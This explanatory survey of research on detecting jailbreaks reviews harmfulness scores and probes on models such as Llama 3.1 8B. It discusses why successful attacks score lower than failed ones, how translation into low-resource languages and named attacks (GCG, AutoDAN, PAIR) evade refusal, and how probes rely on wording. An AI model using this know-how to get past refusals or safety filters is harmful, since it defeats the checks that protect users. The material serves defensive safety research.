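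Among the wrapped requests, the 27 successful attacks had higher harmfulness scores than the 73 failed ones in only 22% of pairs, an AUROC of 0.22. The estimate is rough because so few attacks succeeded, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is well below chance. The researchers also sampled five new answers to each prompt and combined them in three ways, and the outcome AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252. Successful plain requests also tended to score lower than failed ones, so the wrappers didn't create this pattern, although only five plain requests succeeded.

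### Why the ranking reverses

A score can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly and still rank successful attacks below failed ones. Suppose a model refuses every request with a harmfulness score above 5. Five harmful requests score 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and three harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, so the AUROC for harmful intent is 1.0. The model answers the harmful requests at 3 and 4 and refuses the other three. Every successful attack therefore scores below every failed one, which makes the outcome AUROC 0 even though the score predicts refusal perfectly.

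An outcome AUROC of 0.220 for harmful answers is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.780 for failed attacks. If most failed attacks ended in refusal, the score predicted fairly well which harmful requests Llama would refuse. This is what we would expect if recognising harm and refusing are linked, but it means a high score shouldn't be read as a warning that an attack will work.

A filter that blocked low-scoring prompts wouldn't be useful, because harmless prompts also score low and it would mostly block ordinary users.

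Borderline requests could also contribute to the reversal. A mildly harmful request may score low and be more likely to get an answer, even if the score has no influence on refusal. Luo and colleagues partly tested this with a statistical model that controlled for each request's plain score, its plain outcome and the wrapper family. Lower wrapped scores were still associated with more successful attacks, so differences already visible in the plain score don't fully explain the link.

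Luo and colleagues suggest "representational decoupling" as an explanation, in which a wrapper would weaken the features the score relies on and separately change whatever governs compliance. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since their experiment can't identify the cause.

Across the model's 1,024 attention heads, those that ranked harmful intent best also tended to rank attack success most backwards, with a correlation of −0.85. A simple threshold on the overall score would produce most of this pattern, even if different heads didn't specialise in harm and compliance. When the researchers simulated outcomes that depended only on whether the score crossed such a threshold, the correlation still averaged −0.71.

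### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues then used the score to filter the 100 wrapped harmful prompts. They set two cutoffs using only harmless prompts, aiming to block 5% and 10% of them. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 5.7% and 11.1%.

| | No filter | 5% cutoff | 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks blocked, of 73 | 0 | 31 | 59 |
| Successful attacks blocked, of 27 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
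| Prompts admitted | 100 | 65 | 33 |
| Successful attacks admitted | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Success rate among admitted prompts | 27.0% | 35.4% | 57.6% |

At the 5% cutoff, the filter stops 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed and 14.8% of those that would have worked. Of the 65 prompts it admits, 23 succeed, a rate of 35.4% compared with 27.0% without the filter, so admission is not a sign that a prompt is safe.

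The filter still reduces the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop one or two of the 27 successful attacks, so the filter stops about 2.6 times as many while blocking the same share of harmless prompts. The rising success rate also depends on testing only harmful prompts. In that test, the rate of harmful answers among admitted prompts was 8.4 percentage points higher with the filter than with random blocking. When the researchers added an equal number of wrapped harmless prompts, the difference shrank to 0.7 points.

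Of the successful attacks that get past the filter at this cutoff, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% to requests that it would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to the general drop in scores caused by wrapping, and only 24% to the reversed ranking. At the 10% cutoff, the share due to the reversal rises to 53%. Some of that share may reflect differences between wrapper families, which the calculation doesn't separate out.

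### Explanations that the controls exclude

Attention-based detectors usually read from positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper can change the score just by shifting those positions. The artificial tokens avoid this because they always sit in the same position, before the user's text.

Inserting tokens could distort the model's processing, so Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a score read at the same place without inserting anything. Its outcome AUROC was 0.149. Another score compares how strongly the model favours refusal words and agreement words as it starts its answer, and its outcome AUROC was 0.248. Neither the inserted tokens nor the use of attention can be the only cause of the low AUROCs.

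Dilution is harder to rule out. A token's attention weights add up to one, so extra text can leave less attention for the tokens at the start. Total attention to the 13-token system section did fall, from 0.383 for plain prompts to 0.225 for wrapped ones. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each reading by that total and training a new classifier on the results. Its outcome AUROC was 0.351, so dilution may exaggerate the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. Prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

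The wrapper families are another possible source, because a family with unusually low scores might also have an unusually high success rate. Comparing each score with its family's average changed the outcome AUROC to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444). Successful attacks had lower average scores than failed attacks in all five families, but three families had only two successes each.

### How far a jailbreak lowers the score

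The drop in scores under wrapping fits earlier work on activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven chat models. To build a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of the wording and sentence structure. They then compared the average activations of the harmful and harmless requests at the last token. These matched requests leave less room for differences in topic or style than most of the datasets discussed so far.

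Successful jailbreaks lowered the similarity between the prompt's activations and this direction at the end of the request. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But a larger drop didn't mean a more effective attack. The "poems" jailbreak caused one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, "evil confidant" had a smaller effect on harmfulness but succeeded about 96% of the time.

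Luo and colleagues found something similar for individual requests. Of the 95 harmful requests that got no harmful answer when plain, 23 got one when wrapped in a jailbreak. These 23 tended to have lower wrapped scores than the other 72 (AUROC 0.254). The change in score from plain to wrapped separated the two groups less well (AUROC 0.421, where 0.5 is chance). A refusal threshold would explain this too. If a model refuses requests that score above 5, it still refuses one that falls from 9 to 6 but answers one that falls from 6 to 4, despite the smaller drop.

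Ball and colleagues averaged over successful attacks only, so their measurements don't show whether successes score lower than failures of the same type. Their steering experiments add evidence about causes. For each jailbreak type, they computed a "jailbreak vector" by subtracting the average activation for plain requests from the average for jailbroken ones. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it processed attacks that had previously succeeded, including attacks of other types. They also tried the vectors with the component along the harmfulness direction removed. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked, so lower numbers mean steering restored more of the model's safety.

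| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism that many jailbreaks share, though not the only one. Removing the harmfulness part of the vectors made them far less effective in four of these models but made almost no difference in MPT 7B.

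The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the table suggests. Most jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the activations towards harmfulness. That push makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it could stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. The part left over after the removal may also contain information about harm, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, because a single direction may not capture all of it.

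### Where the reversal weakens

The main result comes from one model and 27 successful attacks. Luo and colleagues also ran the same requests on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and built a version of the score from each model. On Qwen, the Qwen-based score had an outcome AUROC of 0.078, but there were only 10 successful attacks. On Mistral, the Mistral-based score had an outcome AUROC of 0.470 (interval 0.345 to 0.598), which is consistent with chance.

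Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the plain requests and 70 of the wrapped ones. Fourteen requests changed from failure to success when wrapped, and 12 changed the other way. The wrappers had almost no overall effect, so Mistral's results provide little evidence about attacks that overcome a refusal. They also fit the threshold explanation, since recognising harm can't do much to prevent harmful answers in a model that seldom refuses.

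The researchers next tested seven stronger attacks on Llama. The table below gives each attack's success rate and outcome AUROC, with results from the second judge, Qwen3-14B, in the last column. The two judges' harmfulness labels often differed.

| Attack | Success, plain → attacked (Llama Guard 3) | Outcome AUROC (Llama Guard 3) | Outcome AUROC (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11% → 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
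| AutoDAN | 5% → 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2% → 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 2% → 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 10% → 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 10% → 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| PAIR | 5% → 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Only GCG and AutoDAN are clearly below chance under both judges. AutoDAN-Turbo and TAP are clearly below chance under one judge, and Best-of-N, Many-shot and PAIR are clearly below it under neither. No interval lies above chance, so these results don't suggest that a high score predicts success, but the reversal is far from consistent across attacks.

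These results also overlap heavily, because all 23 (14 in the table and nine from the comparison of models) draw on the same pool of 200 requests. Luo and colleagues calculate that they carry about as much information as 2.5 independent results. An analysis that allows for the overlap gives a pooled outcome AUROC of 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422. The reversal is therefore probably real on average, but the seven attacks don't each confirm it independently.

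The effect was also smaller on 350 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, of which 133 succeeded. The main score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359, and the version without inserted tokens had 0.449. Llama Guard, applied to the prompts alone, had 0.625.

### Training a probe on success

A prompt's internal features can still help predict whether an attack will work. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention features, using behaviour labels instead, and tested it on each request with all versions of that request held out of training. Its outcome AUROC among wrapped harmful prompts was 0.930, compared with 0.780 for the reversed harmfulness score. A baseline that used only each wrapper family's success rate reached about 0.77, so the classifier had learned more than which families work best. If it blocked as many harmful prompts as the 5% filter, about 4 of the 65 admitted attacks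 would succeed, compared with 23 under that filter. This comparison does not control for how many harmless prompts each would block.

The classifier also reached 0.875 on a wrapper family left out of training. On WildJailbreak its AUROC was 0.725, against 0.651 for the best classifier that used word counts. The confidence interval for that difference is 0.016 to 0.139, so the internal features may add very little beyond word counts on this dataset. The WildJailbreak figure also seems to come from training and testing on different parts of that dataset. If so, it doesn't show that a classifier trained on the five wrapper families would work on natural jailbreaks.

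*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. The researchers trained probes to predict success from the activation at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. When training and test prompts came from the same methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Half of the prompts in these tests succeeded, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

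The researchers then took the 10 most successful attack methods and left each one out of training in turn. The linear probes' average accuracy was 41% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 47% on Gemma 7B, 62% on Llama 3.1 8B, 64% on Llama 3.2 3B and 79% on Ministral 8B. Probes with hidden layers did no better overall. The averages seem to include one result for familiar attacks. If so, the true figures for unfamiliar attacks are slightly different.

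Luo and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B as their main model, so the choice of model can't explain why their classifier transferred so much better. Their five wrapper families are all fixed templates applied to one set of requests, and probably resemble each other more than Kirch and colleagues' methods do. Luo and colleagues don't claim that their classifier would transfer across very different kinds of attack.

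The measures also differ. A probe can rank attacks in the right order and still have an accuracy below 50%, because a cutoff chosen on other attacks may not fit the new ones. Some of the poor transfer could therefore come from the cutoffs, and outcome AUROCs for the left-out attacks would help show whether it does.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt, while Ball and colleagues found signs of a shared mechanism. Both could be right if attacks all shift the model's activations away from harmfulness but differ in what makes an attempt succeed. Steering against that shift could then stop many kinds of attack, even if no single probe could predict their success.

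The features the probes found do seem to affect behaviour. Kirch and colleagues changed the activations until a nonlinear probe predicted jailbreak success or failure, then measured harmful compliance on 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing towards predicted success raised average compliance across the five models from 21% to 41%, and pushing towards predicted failure lowered it to about 5%. A probe can therefore detect a feature that influences refusal and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

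### Reading the start of the answer

Prediction should get easier once the model has begun to answer. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 800 harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes. The model refused 752 and complied with 47. Xu averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each answer, then measured whether this average was closer to the activations from earlier refusals or from earlier harmful answers.

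On the test set, this score separated 14 harmful answers from 226 refusals with an AUROC of 0.960, but it performed much less well at a fixed cutoff. The accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 that Xu reports imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers but also flagged 27 refusals, so only about a third of its alarms were correct. Harmful answers were so rare that flagging just 12% of the refusals produced more false alarms than correct ones.

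The score also has an advantage over prompt-based probes because it uses the start of the answer. By the eighth token, the answer may already have opened with an apology or an agreement to help, and the activations reflect those words. A simple classifier that read the same eight tokens as text might do as well, but Xu doesn't report one. Xu tried analysing the prompt alone before choosing to analyse the answer, and describes prediction from the prompt as still difficult because it isn't yet settled whether the model will refuse or comply. The 0.930 that Luo and colleagues obtained from prompts suggests that much of the outcome can be predicted at that stage, at least for familiar kinds of wrapper on a larger model.

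## Low-resource languages: weak separation or unused recognition

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Swahili or Yoruba, even without a jailbreak prompt. The model may separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in languages with little training data. Or it may still recognise the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. A separation score could reveal the first problem but might miss the second.

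### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They sent each model 572 harmful prompts per language and measured the compliance rate, the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

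Removing the English refusal direction while the models answered in other languages raised compliance in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, so a missing refusal mechanism can't explain most of the gap. Yoruba was a partial exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

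Harmful and harmless activations overlapped more in other languages than in English, and the harmful prompts that got answers lay between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation weakens the refusal signal and is a key reason translated attacks work.

### Silhouette scores and compliance

They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and b the average distance to the prompts in the other group. Then

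silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the average over all prompts is the score for the language. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the groups are tight and far apart. The table gives each silhouette score, followed by the compliance rate.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.31 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (1.4%) |
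| Thai | 0.24 (10.0%) | 0.21 (21.0%) | 0.28 (4.5%) |
| Chinese | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.28 (3.1%) |
| Yoruba | 0.32 (82.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, but Yoruba comes second in Llama and Qwen, even though both comply with harmful prompts far more often in Yoruba than in any other language. Llama in Yoruba and Gemma in English have almost the same score, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts and Gemma with 0.4%. Weak separation explains Gemma's results better. Across the eight languages with published scores, the Spearman correlation between separation and refusal is 0.81 in Gemma and 0.23 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

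Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and adds three more. On Qwen2.5 14B, separation tracked compliance closely:

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
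| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

But the pattern doesn't hold between models. For Yoruba, both the silhouette score and compliance were much lower in this model than in Qwen2.5 7B.

Even a close match wouldn't show that poor separation causes compliance. Both studies measured activations at the markers after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track refusal more than harmfulness. Activations there for a harmful request may resemble those for harmless requests simply because the model is about to answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers a stage after the model has identified the harm.

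### Harmful prompts with lower scores

Aziz and colleagues extended the same collection of prompts to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They still refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group.

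These rates depend on the judge. Gemma failed to refuse 56.6% of the Yoruba prompts according to Wang and colleagues' judge, but 33.4% according to Aziz and colleagues' judge. A human check found that Aziz and colleagues' judge tends to overcount refusals. Yoruba is also an odd test case, because Qwen refused only 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. In those languages, removing the direction nearly eliminated refusal in Qwen and cut the refusal rate below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the direction influences behaviour. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several in which the models seldom refused. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on this direction, so fewer of them reached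 the range in which models usually refuse. These lower scores could therefore cause missed refusals even where a probe separates the prompts well.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Wang and colleagues found poor separation and Aziz and colleagues found good separation, even though their prompts and models overlap heavily. One reason is that a silhouette score depends on every number in the activation, while the AUROC here depends only on position along one direction.

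Suppose two harmless prompts have activations (0, 0) and (0, 10), and two harmful ones have (1, 0) and (1, 10). The first number might reflect harm and the second the topic. A probe that reads only the first number has an AUROC of 1.0. But each prompt is 10 away from the other in its group and only about 5.5 away, on average, from the two in the opposite group, so the silhouette score is about (5.5 − 10)/10 = −0.45. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, many of them unrelated to harm, so a clear difference along one direction may have little effect on the silhouette score.

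Neither measure can detect a shift that moves every activation in a language by the same amount, even if the shift puts harmful prompts below the level that triggers refusal. Such a shift could explain why Llama refuses far less in Yoruba than in German despite having a higher silhouette score in Yoruba.

The two explanations may partly describe the same change. If harmful prompts' scores fall and harmless prompts' scores don't, the separation between the groups weakens, but AUROC may hardly change, as in the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues studied. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, using harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones. The harmfulness directions in English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel in the middle of the network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.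 But the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages.

### Raising the scores

If low scores cause missed refusals, raising the scores should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues added their harmfulness direction in increasing amounts, and refusal recovered in many low-resource settings. Low-resource languages needed larger amounts than high-resource ones, as expected if their scores are shifted downward.

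This evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding enough of such a direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. The same concern applies to *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, which imposes the English refusal direction on prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. A better test adds the same amount of a direction to harmful and harmless requests and compares the effects. In Sarvam-30B, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the answers. The model must therefore have already represented the two kinds of request differently, in a way that affected refusal.

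Aziz and colleagues made the push depend on a classifier that uses ten directions derived from high-resource languages. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction; otherwise, it removes that direction. For one version of the classifier, they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to the training data. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, and compared their method with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. The table shows averages over the three models and six low-resource languages.

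| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Classifier, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Classifier, 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, same examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same examples | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The two earlier methods are weak baselines here, since CAST did no better than the unmodified models and AdaSteer did much worse. The rise from 34.0 for the unmodified models to 54.5 is more informative.

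Llama's results show most clearly why a cutoff from one language may not work in another. The method reduced its selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 without target-language examples, but raised it to 41.5 with them. Some of that gain may come from better classifier weights, because the examples helped train the classifier as well as set its cutoff. But in a separate test that changed only the cutoff, one or two examples per class often improved classification.

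### Requests that still got no refusal

Even with the examples, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests in the low-resource languages. In Gemma, the classifier had misclassified 94% of these requests as harmless, so better detection might help. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful, but adding the direction still did not produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split almost equally between the two causes.

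Qwen in Amharic is the most extreme case that Aziz and colleagues describe. The classifier recognised 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even after the push. Low harmfulness scores alone can't explain these failures. The push may have been too small, or something later in the model may have prevented a refusal.

Some of these answers may also have been harmless, because the judge counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) suggests that misunderstanding is common. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. In a check of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5%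 either deflected the request because of its language or failed to produce a usable answer.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report come from comparing harmful requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions, which differ in style as well as harmfulness. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether this made the task too easy. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to nine other languages. One test compared AdvBench requests with Alpaca instructions, and the other used XSTest, in which harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table shows AUROCs for some of the languages on Qwen2.5 7B.

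| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, showed nearly the same pattern. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that a better cutoff can't fully fix it.

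Poor translation could also explain the drop in AUROC. To check this, the prompts were translated back into English and compared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, this check can miss translation errors that make a harmless prompt sound violent. XSTest includes harmless uses of violent words, such as killing a computer process. If the translation uses a verb that applies only to killing people, the prompt may sound violent, but translating it back still gives "kill".

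The probes' training data also did not include the target languages. A low AUROC shows that the English probe fits poorly, but the model could still represent harm in another way. Adding training languages may not help. When Li and colleagues retrained a harm probe on ten languages, its mean AUROC in a multilingual test fell by 0.006.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report even weaker transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were along the English direction, as a percentage of the separation in English. It was below 10% for most combinations of language and model, though it reached 27% for Swahili in Llama. They didn't generate answers, so they couldn't test whether the weaker separation reduced refusal.

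A small remaining difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts can still give a high AUROC if scores vary little within each group. But for Swahili in Qwen the value was about −1%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with good separation along the same direction. The studies used different prompts and computed their directions differently, so the choice of prompts may again explain much of the disagreement.

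### Minionese: similar weakness, different attack success

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, used closely matched prompts in 18 languages. They paired 385 harmful AdvBench requests with harmless versions of similar length and structure. For example, they matched a request for a letter inciting violence with one for a letter encouraging peace. They then altered the prompts in four ways:

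- Standard translation puts the whole prompt into another language.
- Code-switching translates only the words that differ between the harmful and harmless versions.
- Transliteration writes a translated prompt in a different script.
- Translationese translates the prompt into the other language, back into English and out again.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Their main separation results cover only standard translation. Probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 in the three higher-resource groups of languages, which include Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In the lowest-resource group, the AUROCs for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues used a middle layer and less closely matched prompts, which may explain why even their weakest results stayed well above chance.

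Swahili had high AUROCs, but its silhouette scores were well below those of the other languages in its group. Attacks in Swahili succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen and 95% on Aya. The silhouette score was therefore the better predictor of vulnerability in Swahili, although the high AUROCs indicate that the models still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

Separation did not predict which models were safer. All three models separated prompts poorly in the lowest-resource group, but their average attack success rates there under standard translation were about 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Aya's silhouette score fell the most between the highest- and lowest-resource groups, yet it had the lowest attack success rate in the lowest-resource group.

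The Aya figures appear inconsistent, however. Ifebi and colleagues report that Aya reached "95% comply" in the lowest group. Five languages and four alterations make 20 combinations, so 95% should mean that Aya mostly complied in 19 of them. But attack success is listed as 0% for transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, which leaves at most 18. An average of 35% under standard translation is also surprisingly low if Aya mostly complied in nearly every combination. If the 35% is wrong, Aya may not be an exception.

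The study also counts any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, after filtering out very short answers and those in an unexpected language. A fluent answer that missed the point could still count. Attack success on Llama reached 97% in Zulu and 98% in Scottish Gaelic. In tests that included both languages, Nguyen and colleagues found that hardly any of the answers without a refusal phrase were specific and convincing. A model that barely understands a language may separate requests poorly and rarely refuse, but it may also provide little dangerous help.

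### Where each explanation fits

Unused recognition is the better explanation for the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, where the same push affected harmful requests far more than harmless ones. It probably also explains many failures in Swahili. Weak separation fits Yoruba and Zulu better, at least in the late layers. The answer for Amharic depends on which harmless prompts the researchers use.

Native speakers could help settle such cases by writing harmful requests and harmless look-alikes directly in the language. Researchers could then train a probe on some of these prompts, test it on the rest and ask the model to restate each request. If the model restates a harmful request correctly and the probe classifies it as harmful, but the model still gives a harmful answer, the recognition is unused. If the model can't restate the request, it needs better language training before anyone can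 interpret its low refusal rate as a safety failure.

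## Disguised and encoded prompts: does the probe read harm or wording

In the language studies, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts depended heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. The same problem arises in English, where harmful and harmless test prompts usually also differ in wording and source. A probe that uses these differences shows shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happens to predict the label in its training data and fails when that feature no longer predicts the label.

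Researchers still often treat high probe scores as evidence that a model recognises harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak for probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that the model's activations contain linearly separable safety information. F1 was only 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one layer of this model needs about 4,100, so they are probably not linear. If they aren't, their accuracy can't establish linear separability.

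### What a word counter can do

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe learned to tell prompts in one harmful dataset from prompts in one harmless dataset, using the last layer's activation at the last token. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was always above 98%.

The researchers then trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which are single words and short word sequences. These classifiers don't use the language model, yet they scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The test therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary, although this doesn't prove that the probes use the same cues as the classifiers. A probe on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, was already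 97.9% accurate.

To separate harm from phrasing, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still labelled 79% of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmful. Across 24 combinations of model and datasets, this share ranged from 63% to 92%. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned AdvBench requests without changing their harmless meaning, the Llama probe flagged only 4%.

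The probes were clearly sensitive to sentence form. Some of the errors might come from the cleaning itself, because the instructions specified similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A useful companion test would reword the original harmful requests in the same way. If the probe still flagged them, it would have to be detecting something besides form.

Vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40–80% of XSTest's alarming but safe prompts.

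### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC this low means the probes still separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order, since a probe with no information would score about 0.5. Suppose a probe adds 5 points for "exploit" and 1 for "server". A malicious request containing "exploit" scores 5, and a harmless one containing "server" scores 1. If the test deletes "exploit" because it is so predictive, the malicious request drops to 0, below the harmless one.

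When Luo and colleagues translated their test prompts into Japanese, their classifiers' rankings mostly reversed. The main classifier had an AUROC of 0.228, and linear classifiers on the same attention features scored 0.01 to 0.08. The researchers attribute this to the translation system, whose Japanese output was unusually repetitive. Reversing the main classifier's scores would give 0.772, close to its results in French and Chinese. But the operator of a deployed filter couldn't make this correction without knowing in advance which prompts needed it.

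Deleting words is also a harsh test of whether a probe detects harm. Without the word "bomb", a request for help building a bomb is no longer clearly harmful, so even a perfect detector should stop flagging it. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a fairer test, comparing malicious prompts with harmless ones that share their vocabulary. This test exposed further weaknesses in standard probes. In a pilot study, training on such pairs made probes substantially more robust.

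### Prompts from new sources

A probe that detects harm should also work on harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this with probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions identified only 7.5% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 15.2% of those from AdvBench.

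A badly placed cutoff can't explain all the results, though it could produce such low figures even if the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless instructions from Dolly than of harmful requests from HarmBench. One Gemma 3 27B probe flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench ones. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly commands. A probe that had learned this difference would miss HarmBench's harmful commands and flag some of Dolly's harmless questions.

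Three of the language models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. A probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly because of how it was trained, even when the model can recognise the harm.

More varied training data reduces the problem. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, using nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941 when its training data included all seven benchmarks and 0.842 when the test benchmark was left out. For Geometry-Lite, which combines measurements from every layer, the averages were 0.955 and 0.898.

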